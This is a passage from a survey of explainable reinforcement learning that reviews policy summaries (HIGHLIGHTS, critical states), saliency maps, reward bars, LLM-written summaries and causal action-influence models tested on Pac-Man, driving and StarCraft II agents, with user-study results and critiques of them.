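At Berkeley, Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018), in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, developed a similar method, partly with DARPA funding. They call a state critical if a few actions are much better than the rest. One of their definitions compares the best action with the average of all actions:

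max Q(s, a) − average Q(s, a) > t

where t is a threshold the researchers set. The other definition uses the policy's action probabilities and calls a state critical when nearly all the probability falls on a few actions. This works only if the agent does not act decisively everywhere, so the researchers trained their agents to earn reward while otherwise acting as randomly as possible. Such an agent settles on particular actions only where the choice matters. In practice, they found the Q-value definition more reliable.

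Huber, Weitz and colleagues (2021), in *Local and global explanations of agent behavior*, used yet another measure when they adapted HIGHLIGHTS-DIV to deep Q-networks. Their Atari version of Pac-Man had nine actions, some of them interchangeable, and two of their three agents clearly neglected certain actions. An agent that rarely tries an action learns little about its value, so the worst Q-value may be meaningless. They measured the gap between the best and the second-best action instead. The three measures can disagree, as two invented states with four actions each show:

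| Q-values of the four actions | Best minus worst | Best minus average | Best minus second best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50, 48, 47, 5 | 45 | 12.5 | 2 |
| 50, 6, 5, 5 | 45 | 33.5 | 44 |

The original HIGHLIGHTS formula can give the same importance score to a state where the agent only has to avoid one bad action and a state where only one action is acceptable.

Huang and colleagues wanted to help people decide whether to use an agent and when to take control from it. A user who looks through an agent's critical states might see a wrong action, see a harmless state that the agent treats as critical, or notice that a dangerous situation is missing. The researchers first tested how people respond to each of these errors, using made-up sets of critical states for Pong. The 72 participants saw either one of these sets or only a statement that the agent won 95% of its games. A wrong action sharply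 lowered trust, but a missing or superfluous critical state made no significant difference to trust ratings. Almost half of those who had seen the agent handle the critical situations correctly still chose to take control in a similar one.

The main study used two neural networks trained to steer a car down a simulated highway, one for 10,000 iterations and the other for 3,000. They crashed about equally often, once every 700 and 640 time steps respectively, but the less trained one failed in a few simple traffic situations that the other could handle. The researchers recorded 10,000 time steps of driving by each network, selected the most critical tenth of the states, sorted them into ten groups of similar states, and showed the most critical state from each group.

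Sixty people saw either these ten critical states, ten random states or a one-minute video for each agent. They then looked at nine traffic situations, seven of them critical, and rated how likely they would be to take control. Only the group shown critical states was significantly more inclined to take control from the worse agent than from the better one. This group also tended to rate the better agent as more trustworthy, but the difference was not statistically significant.

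This is evidence of more appropriate trust, but the analysis combined all seven critical situations. It therefore shows that people could tell the two agents apart, but not that they would intervene when the worse one was about to fail. The critical-states group was also less inclined than the others to take control from either agent, so some of its extra trust in the worse agent may have been misplaced.

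### Choosing examples for a modelled user

HIGHLIGHTS and critical states make no assumption about how a viewer will use the examples. Another approach starts from a model of the viewer and chooses the examples from which that viewer could best reconstruct the agent's whole policy. Huang had earlier worked on such a method with David Held, Pieter Abbeel and Anca Dragan. Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization*, state the general problem as follows:

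choose k examples T to maximise similarity(π̂(T, M), π)

where M is the assumed model of the user, π̂(T, M) is the policy such a user would infer from the examples, and π is the agent's real policy.

Huang's group assumed that people use inverse reinforcement learning, in which they infer what the agent is rewarded for and then predict the actions that would earn the most reward. Suppose an agent on a coloured grid passes a red tile to reach a blue one. This rules out many possible reward functions, including those in which only red tiles earn points. A good summary for such a viewer rules out as many wrong reward functions as possible. Lage and colleagues added a second model, imitation learning, in which people expect the agent to repeat its action from the most similar example, without considering its goals. For this viewer, their algorithm adds one example at a time, always choosing the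 one that leaves the fewest wrong predictions about the remaining states.

In simulations, each model usually did well with summaries made for it and badly with summaries made for the other. The researchers then chose one summary of each type for each of two tasks, a grid of coloured tiles and a simulation of HIV treatment in which the agent decided which of two drugs to give. On the nine test states for the grid, the simulated viewers predicted 78% to 100% of actions correctly with the matching summary and 11% to 22% with the other.

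Next, 147 people each saw one of these summaries and predicted the agent's action in the same nine states for that task.

| Task | Guessing | Summary made for imitation | Summary made for inferring rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| HIV treatment | 25% | 45% | 33% |
| Coloured grid | 20% | 38% | 37% |

In the HIV task, 78% of participants described something like imitation, such as looking for the most similar blood test, and only one described reasoning about the agent's goal. Participants given the imitation summary did significantly better. The researchers conclude that matching the summary to how people reason can help. However, some of the benefit could have come from greater variety, because the imitation summary showed 12 separate states, while the other showed short sequences in which neighbouring states may have been alike.

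On the grid, more people described inferring rewards (27%) than imitating (15%), and the rest were too vague to classify. The type of summary made no significant difference, even among those who inferred rewards. How people reasoned mattered much more. Those who inferred rewards predicted 66% of actions correctly, compared with 27% for those who imitated, though these groups had only 20 and 11 members. Some people also used information that neither model contained, thinking the agent was heading for the centre of the screen even though the instructions said it responded only to tile colours.

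A wrong user model lowered accuracy by 12 percentage points in one task and had no clear effect in the other. *Toward Robust Policy Summarization* tests whether some summaries work for several kinds of simulated viewer. None did on the grid, but in Pac-Man and the HIV task some worked better than others for viewers they weren't designed for. More recent methods also model the user's beliefs. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning Approach for Policy Summarization* (2025) treats choosing demonstrations as a Bayesian inference problem. In *The Mirror Agent Model* (2026), an agent in a grid of tunnels chooses which cells to point out by predicting what an observer would conclude from them. In early trials it mostly pointed out obstacles and the cells that earned it rewards, and left out cells that would have suggested a different policy.

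### Adding saliency maps and reward bars

A summary shows what an agent does but not why. Two experiments tested whether also explaining each decision would help. Both compared clips chosen by HIGHLIGHTS with randomly sampled clips, which mostly show common situations, and showed each kind with and without the explanations.

Huber and colleagues added saliency maps to policy summaries, making the maps by tracing the chosen action's Q-value back through the network to the pixels. They trained three Pac-Man agents: one with the ordinary reward, one rewarded only for power pills, and one with a heavy penalty for being caught by ghosts. The 133 participants picked up to three objects that they thought mattered most to each agent's strategy, gaining points for right answers and losing them for wrong ones. They also chose the better player from each pair of agents.

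| Clips | Saliency maps | Score for important objects | Better agent chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | No | 1.50 | 54% |
| Random | Yes | 0.73 | 65% |
| HIGHLIGHTS-DIV | No | 2.50 | 70% |
| HIGHLIGHTS-DIV | Yes | 2.55 | 71% |

Without saliency maps, people who saw HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips did significantly better on both tasks than people who saw random clips. With maps, the advantage was significant only for naming important objects. Adding maps did not significantly improve performance on either task. The maps may have helped people choose between agents when the clips were random (p = .062), and people who saw maps were more likely to notice that the agents relied mainly on the area around Pac-Man.

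Several things may have limited the maps' usefulness. They were hard to follow in a moving video, and even in the groups that had them, fewer than a third of participants' reasons mentioned them. Some people in trial runs thought that an agent whose saliency was spread widely must be good because it considered more information, when it had not yet learned what was relevant. The results also matter for the earlier studies of saliency maps and reward bars. Researchers who test explanations of single decisions have to choose which decisions to show, and that choice alone can change how much people understand.

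In *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022) combined HIGHLIGHTS with bars that split each Q-value by type of reward. They ran one study with highway-driving agents (127 people) and another with Pac-Man agents (159 people). Participants had to say which of two rewards each agent prioritised, such as driving fast or staying in the right-hand lane, and the reward bars were more useful for this than the HIGHLIGHTS summaries.

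Bars significantly improved answers in both studies. HIGHLIGHTS clips improved them only in Pac-Man, perhaps because the highway agents could not behave in very different ways. Overall, bars with HIGHLIGHTS were no better than bars with randomly chosen states, but they may have helped when an agent's rewards were similar in size. One driving agent earned 8 points for speeding up and 5 for changing lanes. With both aids, 55% of people judged this agent correctly, compared with 44% with bars alone and 26% with HIGHLIGHTS alone, though the ranges of uncertainty overlapped.

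The task suited the bars well, since participants had to identify the priorities that the bars display. In Pac-Man, the researchers had also worked out the right answers partly from the agents' Q-values, which the bars showed. Because bars take time to read, the groups with bars saw still images while the others saw video, so the format differed as well as the explanation. The agents also used hybrid reward architecture, so their bars could overstate future rewards, as in Cliffworld. This could mislead someone predicting an agent's next move, though perhaps not someone ranking its priorities.

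### Summaries written by language models

People who watch clips of an agent still have to find the pattern in its behaviour themselves. *SySLLM* (Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir, 2025) uses a language model to find it for them. It describes each observation and action in words, such as a list of nearby objects followed by "turn left", and GPT-4 Turbo then summarises the agent's behaviour from the descriptions of 50 runs. Because the model's answers vary, *SySLLM* generates ten summaries and picks one that is moderately similar to the others, to avoid the vaguest and the most idiosyncratic.

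Six graduate students who worked on reinforcement learning watched videos of agents in small grid worlds and wrote their own summaries. The model's summaries covered 81% of the students' points, with partial matches counted as half. The students also checked the model's points and supported 82% of them on the same scale. The students who judged one of these points, that an agent frequently checked for walls in its path, all rejected it.

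A study with 192 people then compared the text with HIGHLIGHTS-DIV videos. About three quarters preferred the text for understanding the agent's overall behaviour. But when participants had to pick which of three short videos showed the agent from a summary, the text gave no significant advantage on any of the three questions. The statistics therefore support only the first half of the abstract's claim that the text summaries match or surpass the videos on this task. For an agent that could see only nearby cells, people who read the text were significantly more confident but not significantly more accurate.

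Some participants liked the text because they thought it explained why the agent acted as it did. One believed it had revealed code the agent was using. The language model was given only descriptions of the agent's observations, actions and rewards, so any reason it gave was a guess based on behaviour. Newer language models would probably make fewer mistakes than GPT-4 Turbo, but with the same input, their explanations of the agent's reasons would still be guesses.

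### Diagrams of memory and teamwork

A diagram can describe a policy without selecting particular moments to show. This is especially useful for agents with a recurrent network, which carries a memory from one step to the next, so two identical frames can lead to different actions. For example, a robot might turn left because of a sign it passed two rooms earlier, and a clip that starts in the room where it turns would not show why.

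In 2019 Anurag Koul, Sam Greydanus and Alan Fern turned recurrent agents into finite-state machines. They inserted small networks that compress an agent's memory and observations into a limited number of codes, then recorded which code followed which during play. From this record they could draw a diagram of the agent. Each circle is a memory state with an action attached, and each arrow is an observation that moves the agent to another state. An agent that played Pong perfectly needed only three memory states and ten kinds of observation.

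Standard algorithms shrink such diagrams by merging states that produce the same behaviour. Mohamad Danesh, Koul, Fern and Saeed Khorram objected in 2021 that this can combine states that mean different things to a person. They simplified the full machine in ways that kept the policy's main decision points.

Teams of agents pose another problem, because each agent has its own policy and may not know what the others are doing. Boggess, Kraus and Feng (2025), in *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies*, summarise a team's run as a diagram of completed tasks. Suppose robot 1 clears a road and then rescues a victim, while robot 2 puts out a fire and then helps with the same rescue. The method:

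1. Creates a node for each task and labels it with the robots that completed it, so the rescue has both robots' names.
2. Draws an arrow from each robot's task to its next one, here from the road to the rescue and from the fire to the rescue.
3. Removes any arrow that other arrows already imply.

No arrow connects the road and the fire, so the diagram doesn't show which came first. If each robot's behaviour were shown in a separate chart, side by side, the user would have to work out which robots cooperated with each other.

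In a study, 20 people each used both kinds of summary. On average, they answered 4.25 of six questions correctly with the new method and 3.1 with separate charts, a significant difference. The questions were about which robots could do a task, which were most likely to do it, and which tasks had to come first. Participants saw the diagrams as tables and lists of rules, so the study tested the information in the diagrams more than the drawings.

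Each diagram covers only one run. In the largest search-and-rescue test, with nine agents and seven tasks, 100 runs produced 100 different diagrams. The researchers suggest showing the most common diagram, and their user study showed the three most frequent plans. Choosing by frequency does not work when every run produces a different diagram.

### What high-stakes clips leave out

A summary made of high-stakes moments is unrepresentative by design. *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes the clips HIGHLIGHTS selects as representative of an agent's best performance, and proposes wider criteria so that summaries also reveal limitations. This criticism is partly fair, but the HIGHLIGHTS-DIV summary of the weakest Pac-Man agent did show it getting caught. *Local Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out that an agent is not necessarily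 trying to reach the states where its choice matters, so a user who wants to know its goals may need other examples. In Huber and colleagues' study, however, HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips helped people identify the Pac-Man agents' goals, perhaps because eating power pills and ghosts is both a goal and a high-stakes moment.

Randomly chosen clips represent an agent's ordinary behaviour better than clips of high-stakes moments do. But in the experiments with Pac-Man and simulated driving, random clips were usually less useful and never clearly better. Participants had to judge which agent was better, what an agent's goal was and when to take over from it, and the answers depend heavily on decisive moments. They were never asked how an agent usually behaves or how often it gets into trouble. Suppose one car needs an emergency stop 50 times in 100 hours and another only five times. If both always stop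 in time, five clips of each car's emergency stops will make them look equally safe.

The agent's own Q-values also determine which moments count as high-stakes. A car that has never learned to watch for pedestrians away from crossings may assign nearly the same value to braking and continuing, so the summary will leave out the situation in which the car is most dangerous. Huang and colleagues want users to treat such a gap as a warning, but in their Pong study a missing critical state did not significantly reduce users' trust. Amir and Amir suggest combining the importance scores of several agents, which would help if at least one agent had learned to recognise the danger.

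## Causal models that answer "why" and "why not" in StarCraft II

A StarCraft II player earns nothing for building a supply depot, but the depot lets the player have more soldiers, who may destroy part of the enemy's army minutes later. A clip of an agent building a depot doesn't show this connection, and a reward bar shows only the points the agent expects at the end. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning through a Causal Lens*, Madumal, Miller and colleagues (2020) describe a way to explain the steps in between. They worked at the University of Melbourne, outside DARPA's program, and started from the theory that people understand events by building models of cause and effect. Their method answers why the agent did something and why it didn't do something else, questions that StarCraft commentators seldom address during a live game.

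*Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Puiutta and Veith, 2020) surveyed 13 explanation methods and found that the developers of only five had studied satisfaction or usefulness among non-experts. Three of those five methods, including the Melbourne method, also compared the agent's action with an alternative.

### Variables, arrows and equations

A structural causal model is a set of variables and equations. External variables, such as the weather, get their values from outside the model. Each internal variable has an equation that calculates its value from the values of its causes. In a drawing of the model, an arrow runs from each cause to its effect.

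Suppose a drone's range in kilometres follows this invented equation:

range = 0.5 × battery charge − loss to wind

With a charge of 40% and 5 km lost to wind, the drone has a range of 15 km and can't reach a camp 18 km away. If the charge were 50% and the wind were the same, the range would be 20 km and the drone would arrive. In Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl's framework, which the Melbourne group used, the low charge is a cause of the failure because a different charge would have prevented it. A correlation between charge and arrivals could not support this conclusion, since both might depend on something else.

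An action influence model is a structural causal model in which each arrow also belongs to one of the agent's actions. A variable can therefore have several equations, one for each action or set of actions that affects it. The researchers used a simplified version of StarCraft II and drew a graph with these parts:

- **Nine variables:** workers, supply depots, barracks, the enemy's location, the number, health and location of the agent's own units, enemy units destroyed, and enemy buildings destroyed
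- **Four actions:** build a supply depot, build barracks, train a soldier, and attack

Soldiers come from barracks, and depots limit how many there can be. So the arrows for "train a soldier" run from depots and barracks to the number of units, and the matching equation applies only when the agent trains a soldier. The variables for destroyed units and destroyed buildings have no outgoing arrows, and the model treats such end points as the agent's rewards.

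The researchers drew the arrows by hand and used regression, which fits a formula to examples, to find the numbers. While the agent trained, they:

1. Saved each state, the action taken, the reward and the next state.
2. Drew random batches from these records.
3. Used each record to update only the equations that belong to the action in it.

A record of the agent building a depot, for example, updates only the equation that predicts the number of depots from the number of workers. With invented numbers, that equation might be depots = 0.6 + 0.2 × workers, which gives three depots for 12 workers. The researchers wanted the equations to approximate the game well enough to compare one action with another, and didn't need an accurate simulation.

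### Why not build barracks?

To explain an action, the method follows the arrows from the variable the action changes to the rewards. For building a supply depot, the chain is:

supply depots → agent's units → enemy units and buildings destroyed

In a bigger graph such a chain could be too long to read, so Madumal and colleagues keep only its first and last links. The first link gives the immediate reason for the action, and the last gives the goal, which psychologists have found especially important when people explain what someone did. The last link includes the variable just before the reward, because a reward alone is only a number. The chain for depots is too short for anything to be dropped, so this example doesn't test whether people miss the middle of a long chain.

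A "why not" question requires a comparison of two chains. In the paper's example, the agent has built a supply depot and a user asks why it did not build barracks. The chain for barracks runs from barracks to the agent's units to the same two rewards. The method then sets the actual state beside a counterfactual one, in which building barracks would have been the agent's choice:

| | Workers | Supply depots | Barracks | Agent's units | Units destroyed | Buildings destroyed |
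|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual state | 12 | 1 | 2 | 22 | 10 | 7 |
| Counterfactual state | 12 | 3 | 2 | 22 | 10 | 7 |

Only the number of depots differs, so the explanation mentions only depots. A template turns the result into a sentence: it is more desirable to build a supply depot, to have more depots, because the goal is to destroy more units and buildings.

The sentence leaves out the most useful part of the calculation: the agent has one depot and would build up to three before moving on to barracks. A user who knew this could predict what the agent would do after two more depots. It is also unclear where the 3 comes from. By the paper's definition, variables before barracks in the graph keep their current values and the equations recalculate those after it, but neither rule changes one depot into three. Elsewhere, the paper calls for the "optimal" number of depots at that moment,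 which presumably comes from the equation for depots.

### Eight predictions by 120 people

Madumal and colleagues tested the explanations on 120 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, 30 in each of four conditions:

- **None:** video of the game only
- **Relevant variables:** statements that an action is likely to increase a certain variable, with a diagram, based on an explanation method from 2009
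- **Causal:** explanations from the action influence model, with the relevant part of the graph
- **Detailed causal:** the same, with the agent's actions broken down into smaller ones

Participants learned to recognise the agent's actions, then watched five 15-second clips from a 22-minute game against StarCraft's built-in opponent. After each clip, participants who received explanations could ask "why" or "why not" about any action, as often as they liked. In the test, participants watched eight new ten-second clips and chose what the agent would do next. Four clips required a causal chain they had already seen, but with different numbers. The other four showed new behaviour that a person could work out by combining chains.

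A correct prediction earned two points, "I don't know" one point and a wrong prediction nothing, so the maximum was 16. Someone who answered "I don't know" every time would have scored 8, only half a point less than the average with no explanation. The researchers therefore also counted the scores with no credit for "I don't know". Halving these gives the number of correct predictions:

| Condition | Original score out of 16 | Score with no credit for "I don't know" | Correct predictions out of 8 |
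|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | 10.90 | 10.90 | 5.45 |
| Detailed causal | 10.20 | 10.10 | 5.05 |
| Relevant variables | 8.97 | 8.93 | 4.47 |
| None | 8.53 | 8.47 | 4.24 |

The scores hardly changed, so people must have answered "I don't know" only a few times in 960 answers. People who received causal explanations made about 1.2 more correct predictions out of eight than people who saw only the video. The video-only score of 4.24 is harder to judge, because the paper describes three options without making clear whether "I don't know" was one of them. Guessing would give 2.7 correct answers if there were three actions to choose from and 4 if there were two, in which case people who saw only the video did little better than chance.

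The four conditions differed significantly overall (p = .003). The paper's table of pairwise tests shows where the differences lay:

| Comparison | Difference in points | p |
|---|---|---|
| Causal and none | 2.40 | .006 |
| Causal and relevant variables | 1.97 | .034 |
| Detailed causal and none | 1.67 | .097 |
| Detailed causal and relevant variables | 1.23 | .316 |
| Causal and detailed causal | 0.73 | .735 |
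| Relevant variables and none | 0.43 | .930 |

The advantage over video alone is statistically significant but imprecisely estimated, with a 95% interval of 0.5 to 4.3 points, or about a quarter of a correct prediction to two. The detailed version did not significantly beat either baseline, so adding smaller actions to the graph had no clear benefit. Naming the relevant variables without showing how one leads to another barely helped.

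This result is better than that of the 124-person experiment with reward bars, where no explanation improved predictions overall. The StarCraft agent had only four actions, which depended on one another in a fairly fixed order, and the explanations conveyed that order. Participants with reward bars had to weigh quantities that changed from map to map.

Two details make the result less certain. Among people with causal explanations, those who asked more questions did not score higher (p = .33). Perhaps the first few answers taught them everything useful, or people who were confused asked more. The researchers also excluded participants who spent too little time on the explanations and tasks. As in the Pac-Man study of counterfactual screens, this may have disproportionately removed careless participants from the groups that had explanations.

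Participants rated the explanations after each clip, on scales from 1 to 5. Compared with relevant variables, causal explanations scored significantly higher for completeness (by 0.87), sufficient detail (1.01) and satisfaction (0.74). Compared with no explanation, only the difference in sufficient detail was significant. Causal explanations raised participants' prediction scores but did not significantly raise their ratings of how well they understood the agent.

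No explanation significantly affected trust either. Participants rated how confident they were in the agent and how predictable, reliable and safe it seemed. The researchers suggest that trust may take longer contact to develop, or that their agent was not a trustworthy StarCraft player. If it wasn't, explanations that raised trust would have been harmful. The study had only one agent, so it could not test whether people relied on a good agent more than on a bad one.

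### A good reason, but perhaps not the agent's

Saulières identifies the need to draw the causal graph by hand as the method's shortcoming. An explanation can mention only variables and links that someone has put in the graph, so if the designers forget that the agent also reacts to the game clock, no explanation will mention it. The Melbourne group argues that people can specify the direction of cause and effect much more easily than the numbers, and can test their assumptions against data. This is reasonable for nine variables in a game with known rules. The group also assumed that linear equations would describe these variables well enough, which might not hold in the full game.

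A more serious problem is that a correct graph of the game may not correctly describe the agent. For example, one agent might build a supply depot when it lacks room for more soldiers, while another builds one every two minutes regardless. The method would explain both agents' depots as a step toward more soldiers and more destruction. Depots do have those effects in the game, but the explanation would misdescribe the second agent's policy. A user who believed it would wrongly expect that agent to stop once it had enough depots.

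Researchers call an explanation faithful if it reflects how the agent reaches its decisions, and plausible if it merely sounds right to a person. The Melbourne group acknowledged the difference in a follow-up, *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020). They wrote that the structural equations model "the environment rather than the policy", and so explain why an action would be a good idea rather than why the agent chose it. Some of the agent's habits may affect the equations, because the data come from its own play, but the graph contains no part of the agent's network.

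The strength of reward bars, by contrast, is that they show the agent's own estimates. Eight participants in the 124-person experiment used them to discover that the agent expected losses that would never occur. An action influence model of that game would probably have presented the agent's moves as sensible.

The 120-person study offers some evidence that the explanations weren't badly misleading, since the researchers scored predictions against what the agent did, and badly misleading explanations should have lowered the scores. But a competent agent in a simple game will usually do what makes sense, so a person can predict many of its actions just by knowing the game. The study can't show that causal explanations would help with an agent that acts for bad reasons, which is the kind a test pilot most needs to detect.

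Madumal and colleagues also tested how well their equations could predict an agent's actions without relying on a human's judgment. Their rule calculates the value each action should produce and picks the action with the largest gap between that value and the current one. If the agent has one depot where the equation gives 3, and two barracks where the equation gives 2.5, the gaps are 2 and 0.5, so the rule predicts a depot. This relies on the agent always correcting the biggest shortfall. As written, the rule also compares raw numbers, although one unit of health may matter much less than one building.

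The rule predicted 94.7% of the agent's actions in the simplified StarCraft but only 56.9% in a task where a two-legged robot learns to walk. The method needs a short list of separate actions, but the robot chooses how much force to apply at its joints from a continuous range. Walking also has no obvious sequence in which one step makes another possible. The researchers say that a model that can't predict the agent would be no use to a person, so this method suits only some agents.

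### What an action makes possible later

The follow-up first examined how people explain agents in their own words. Thirty participants watched StarCraft agents with causal explanations, an older kind of explanation, or none. They then predicted the agent's next action in eight new situations and wrote an explanation each time. The researchers sorted the resulting 240 explanations by content. Participants most often mentioned the agent's actions and features of the game, followed by time, especially what the agent would do later. For example, one participant wrote that the agent would want barracks so it could then train soldiers.

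Psychologists call this an opportunity chain, in which A enables B and B causes C. For example, water from a storm can freeze overnight and make someone slip the next day. The storm makes the fall possible but doesn't cause it directly. Similarly, barracks don't destroy anything themselves, but the agent needs them to train soldiers that can. The researchers call the later action a distal action. However, participants had to predict the agent's next action on the same page where they wrote their explanation, which may have prompted them to think about future actions.

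The new method makes two changes. First, it replaces the structural equations with a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions about the state that ends in an action. The researchers train the tree to copy the agent's recorded choices and keep it small by allowing no more end points than the agent has actions. An explanation uses only the variables that are both on the path to the chosen action and on that action's causal chain.

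Take again the question of why the agent built a supply depot instead of barracks. In the paper's tree, the agent builds a depot if it has at most five units and more than two barracks. To answer the question for an agent with three barracks, the method:

1. Starts with the condition nearest the end of the path, "more than two barracks".
2. Moves the number of barracks just past the threshold, to 1.99.
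3. Runs the altered state through the tree, which now selects "build barracks".
4. Checks that barracks are on the causal chain for this action, and contrasts 3 with 1.99.

Although a player cannot have 1.99 barracks, the answer means that the agent already has more barracks than the level at which it would build another. The earlier method's answer to the same question was that more depots would be desirable. The tree's answer gives a threshold in the agent's behaviour, which a user can check by watching the agent.

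Second, a small recurrent network learns from records of play which later action depends most on the current one. The explanation mentions that later action only if it is also on the current action's causal chain. For example, when the agent trains a soldier, the user learns that the agent has fewer than the optimal 18 units and that training another will let it attack.

The decision tree predicted agents' actions better than the structural equations in all six test worlds. The table shows the best result from three ways of fitting the equations:

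| Test world | Structural equations | Decision tree |
|---|---|---|
| Simplified StarCraft II | 94.7% | 97.4% |
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 86.0% | 96.8% |
| Driving an underpowered car up a hill | 69.7% | 88.7% |
| Taxi picking up passengers | 74.2% | 82.4% |
| Landing a spacecraft | 72.1% | 72.8% |
| Two-legged walking | 56.9% | 68.0% |

This is a step toward faithfulness, because the tree imitates the agent's policy rather than modeling the game. But the tree can predict the right action from a different feature than the one the agent uses. If an agent always has more than two barracks by the tenth minute, a tree that splits on the number of barracks and one that splits on elapsed time will match its actions equally well. The tree's predictions were also wrong about a third of the time for the walking robot.

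### Ninety people and three scenarios

The researchers tested the new explanations on 90 people in three scenarios built with StarCraft II. In the adversarial scenario, the agent built a base and attacked an enemy, as in the earlier study. In the rescue scenario, it found a missing unit and flew it home past enemies. In the collaborative scenario, the agent and the participant each controlled part of the map and had to put up a series of buildings needed to produce an elite unit.

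Every participant went through all three scenarios, with no explanations in one, causal explanations in another and distal explanations in the third. The researchers varied the combinations so that 30 people saw each condition in each scenario. After four clips, participants answered four questions. They predicted the agent's next action in the first two scenarios, and in the collaborative one they said what they would do next to help the agent.

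| Scenario | No explanation | Causal | Distal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 38% | 53% | 60% |
| Rescue | 62% | 71% | 80% |
| Collaborative | 46% | 50% | 81% |

The paper also prints 50% for causal explanations in the adversarial scenario, but its test results fit 53%.

People with distal explanations did significantly better than people with none in all three scenarios, but significantly better than people with causal explanations in only the collaborative scenario (p < .001). The p-values for the other two were .297 and .095, so the follow-up doesn't establish that distal explanations are better than causal ones for predicting an agent.

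The results also provide a second test of the original causal explanations, with weaker support than before. The explanations significantly outperformed having no explanation only in the adversarial scenario (p = .019). That test treats each answer as independent, although every person gave four. When the researchers compared people's total scores, the difference fell just short of significance (p = .056). The benefit was 15 percentage points, the same as in the first study, where correct predictions rose from 53% to 68%. With only 30 people in each group and four questions each, the follow-up could easily have missed an effect of that size.

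The researchers leave open why distal explanations did so well in the collaborative scenario. The reason may be that participants there only had to choose a useful action, rather than predict the agent's, in a project where each building made the next one possible. Distal explanations describe that kind of dependence, so they may have worked as instructions for the game. This would make them valuable to someone who works alongside an agent, but it isn't evidence that the person understands the agent's policy better.

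The ratings followed the same pattern. In the collaborative scenario, about twice as many people gave the top mark to distal explanations as to causal ones (40% versus 20%) on all four scales. The difference was not significant on any scale in the rescue scenario, and in the adversarial scenario it was significant only for sufficient detail.

The follow-up still relied on graphs drawn by hand for each scenario and each of the other five test worlds. It acknowledges that this may be infeasible in larger domains and proposes learning the graph during training as the next step.

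### Learning the graph from play

Saulières lists two later systems, by Sergei Volodin and by Tue Herlau and Rasmus Larsen, that learn a causal graph with few arrows during training. Yu, Ruan and Xing (2023), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via a Causal World Model*, went further and used a learned graph to explain actions. They test every possible arrow by checking whether one variable still helps predict another when all the rest are known. In StarCraft, for example, the number of depots and the game clock rise together. But if the current number of depots and the agent's action are known, the clock doesn't help predict the next number, so there should be no arrow from the clock to depots.

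The result is one graph for all actions. A neural network then learns how strongly each cause matters under each action, and the method drops the weak links to get something like an action influence model. Because the method doesn't need a separate graph for every action, it also works with continuous actions, such as controlling the throttle of a spacecraft. In an artificial world with known causes, it identified 99.3% of the links correctly. Without the test for arrows, the figure fell to 90.0%, and the StarCraft explanations included false claims, such as that depots multiply with time.

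Yu and colleagues applied the method to a StarCraft exercise in which the agent has 15 minutes to train as many marines as possible. The learned graph contained the main rules, including that barracks require a depot and that the number of depots limits the number of marines. But it had no arrow from workers to money, although workers earn money by gathering minerals. The researchers say the agent tried to build more workers too rarely for the data to show the effect.

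A person drawing the graph would have included that arrow, and the explanations would then have credited the agent with a reason it had little chance to learn. The arrow's absence from the learned graph reflects the agent's experience, so someone debugging the agent could use it as a clue that the agent needs to explore more. But a user who took the graph as a guide to StarCraft would be misled, because the missing relationship does exist in the game.

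In this exercise, the agent also trained on simulated play generated by the causal model. Yu, Ruan and Xing argue that this makes explanations more faithful, because the same model guides the agent's learning and explains its decisions. The argument has some force, since the simulated play contains only links that are in the model. But a separate neural network still chooses the actions, and the model doesn't show how that network uses what it learned. The researchers did not test the explanations on people. They also had to choose the variables themselves, reducing the game's hundreds to six.

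Zhang, Papenhausen and Mueller (2026), in *CausalXRL*, object to tying arrows to actions at all. In a war game with many units, an arrow from attacking units to the enemy's base is always present, because attacking is all those units can do. The arrow adds little to what viewers can see by watching. They instead look for links between strategic quantities, such as the number of each type of unit on each side. For every pair, they fit a statistical model that predicts the change in one quantity from the other, holding the remaining quantities constant. They draw an arrow if at least 97.5% of the estimated effects have the same sign.

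One of their graphs comes from MicroRTS, a small strategy game made for research. It showed that the blue side's barracks increase its ranged units, which reduce the red side's heavy units. A few steps later, a ranged unit from new barracks destroyed a red heavy unit. The graph also showed blue ranged and heavy units reducing each other's numbers. One expert found this confusing until the experimenter explained that the two types compete for the same production.

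Zhang and colleagues tested how well their graphs and an ordinary decision tree predict an agent's actions. In a simple version of MicroRTS, the graphs were right 86.0% of the time and the tree 80.3%. On the easier task of balancing a pole, the tree did better, with 94.1% against the graphs' 91.4%. They state that the graphs approximate the agent's behaviour and do not recover its internal reasoning.

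Eight experienced strategy gamers then predicted what would happen a few steps after a given state. They answered all eight questions correctly with the causal graphs, and four of eight when they instead had SHAP scores and could look back at earlier states. The researchers call this evidence exploratory, and eight answers per condition are too few to show how large the benefit is. The participants also had to predict events in the game, which depend on both players, rather than just the agent's next action.

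Learning a graph removes the need for an expert to draw the arrows, but someone still has to choose the variables. *Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models* (2026) places action influence models and their successors among methods that work at the level of the environment or the policy, without giving causal structure to the concepts a network learns. Learning a graph only by watching an agent play also requires assuming that the variables include every important cause. Researchers can rely less on that assumption if they intervene. In *Learning Nonlinear Causal Reductions to Explain Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Kekić, Schneider and colleagues (2025) randomly nudged a trained agent's actions and measured the effect on its total reward.

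## Causal experiments on trained agents: the CAMEL project

An action influence model describes the game rather than the agent, so its explanation of a move may not match the agent's actual reason. Charles River Analytics tried to avoid this problem by experimenting on the agent itself in CAMEL (Causal Models to Explain Learning), a project it led with the University of Massachusetts and Brown University. The four-year contract was worth close to $8 million, according to the company's project page, *CAMEL*. The team wanted a causal model in which things a person would notice in the game cause the agent's actions.

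### From an altered game to a sentence

The method starts with concepts that a user would recognise, such as an enemy or an unvisited part of the board. According to Gunning and Aha, the team then runs experiments that systematically include or remove each concept. The team fits a causal model to the results, and software turns the model's output into a narrative.

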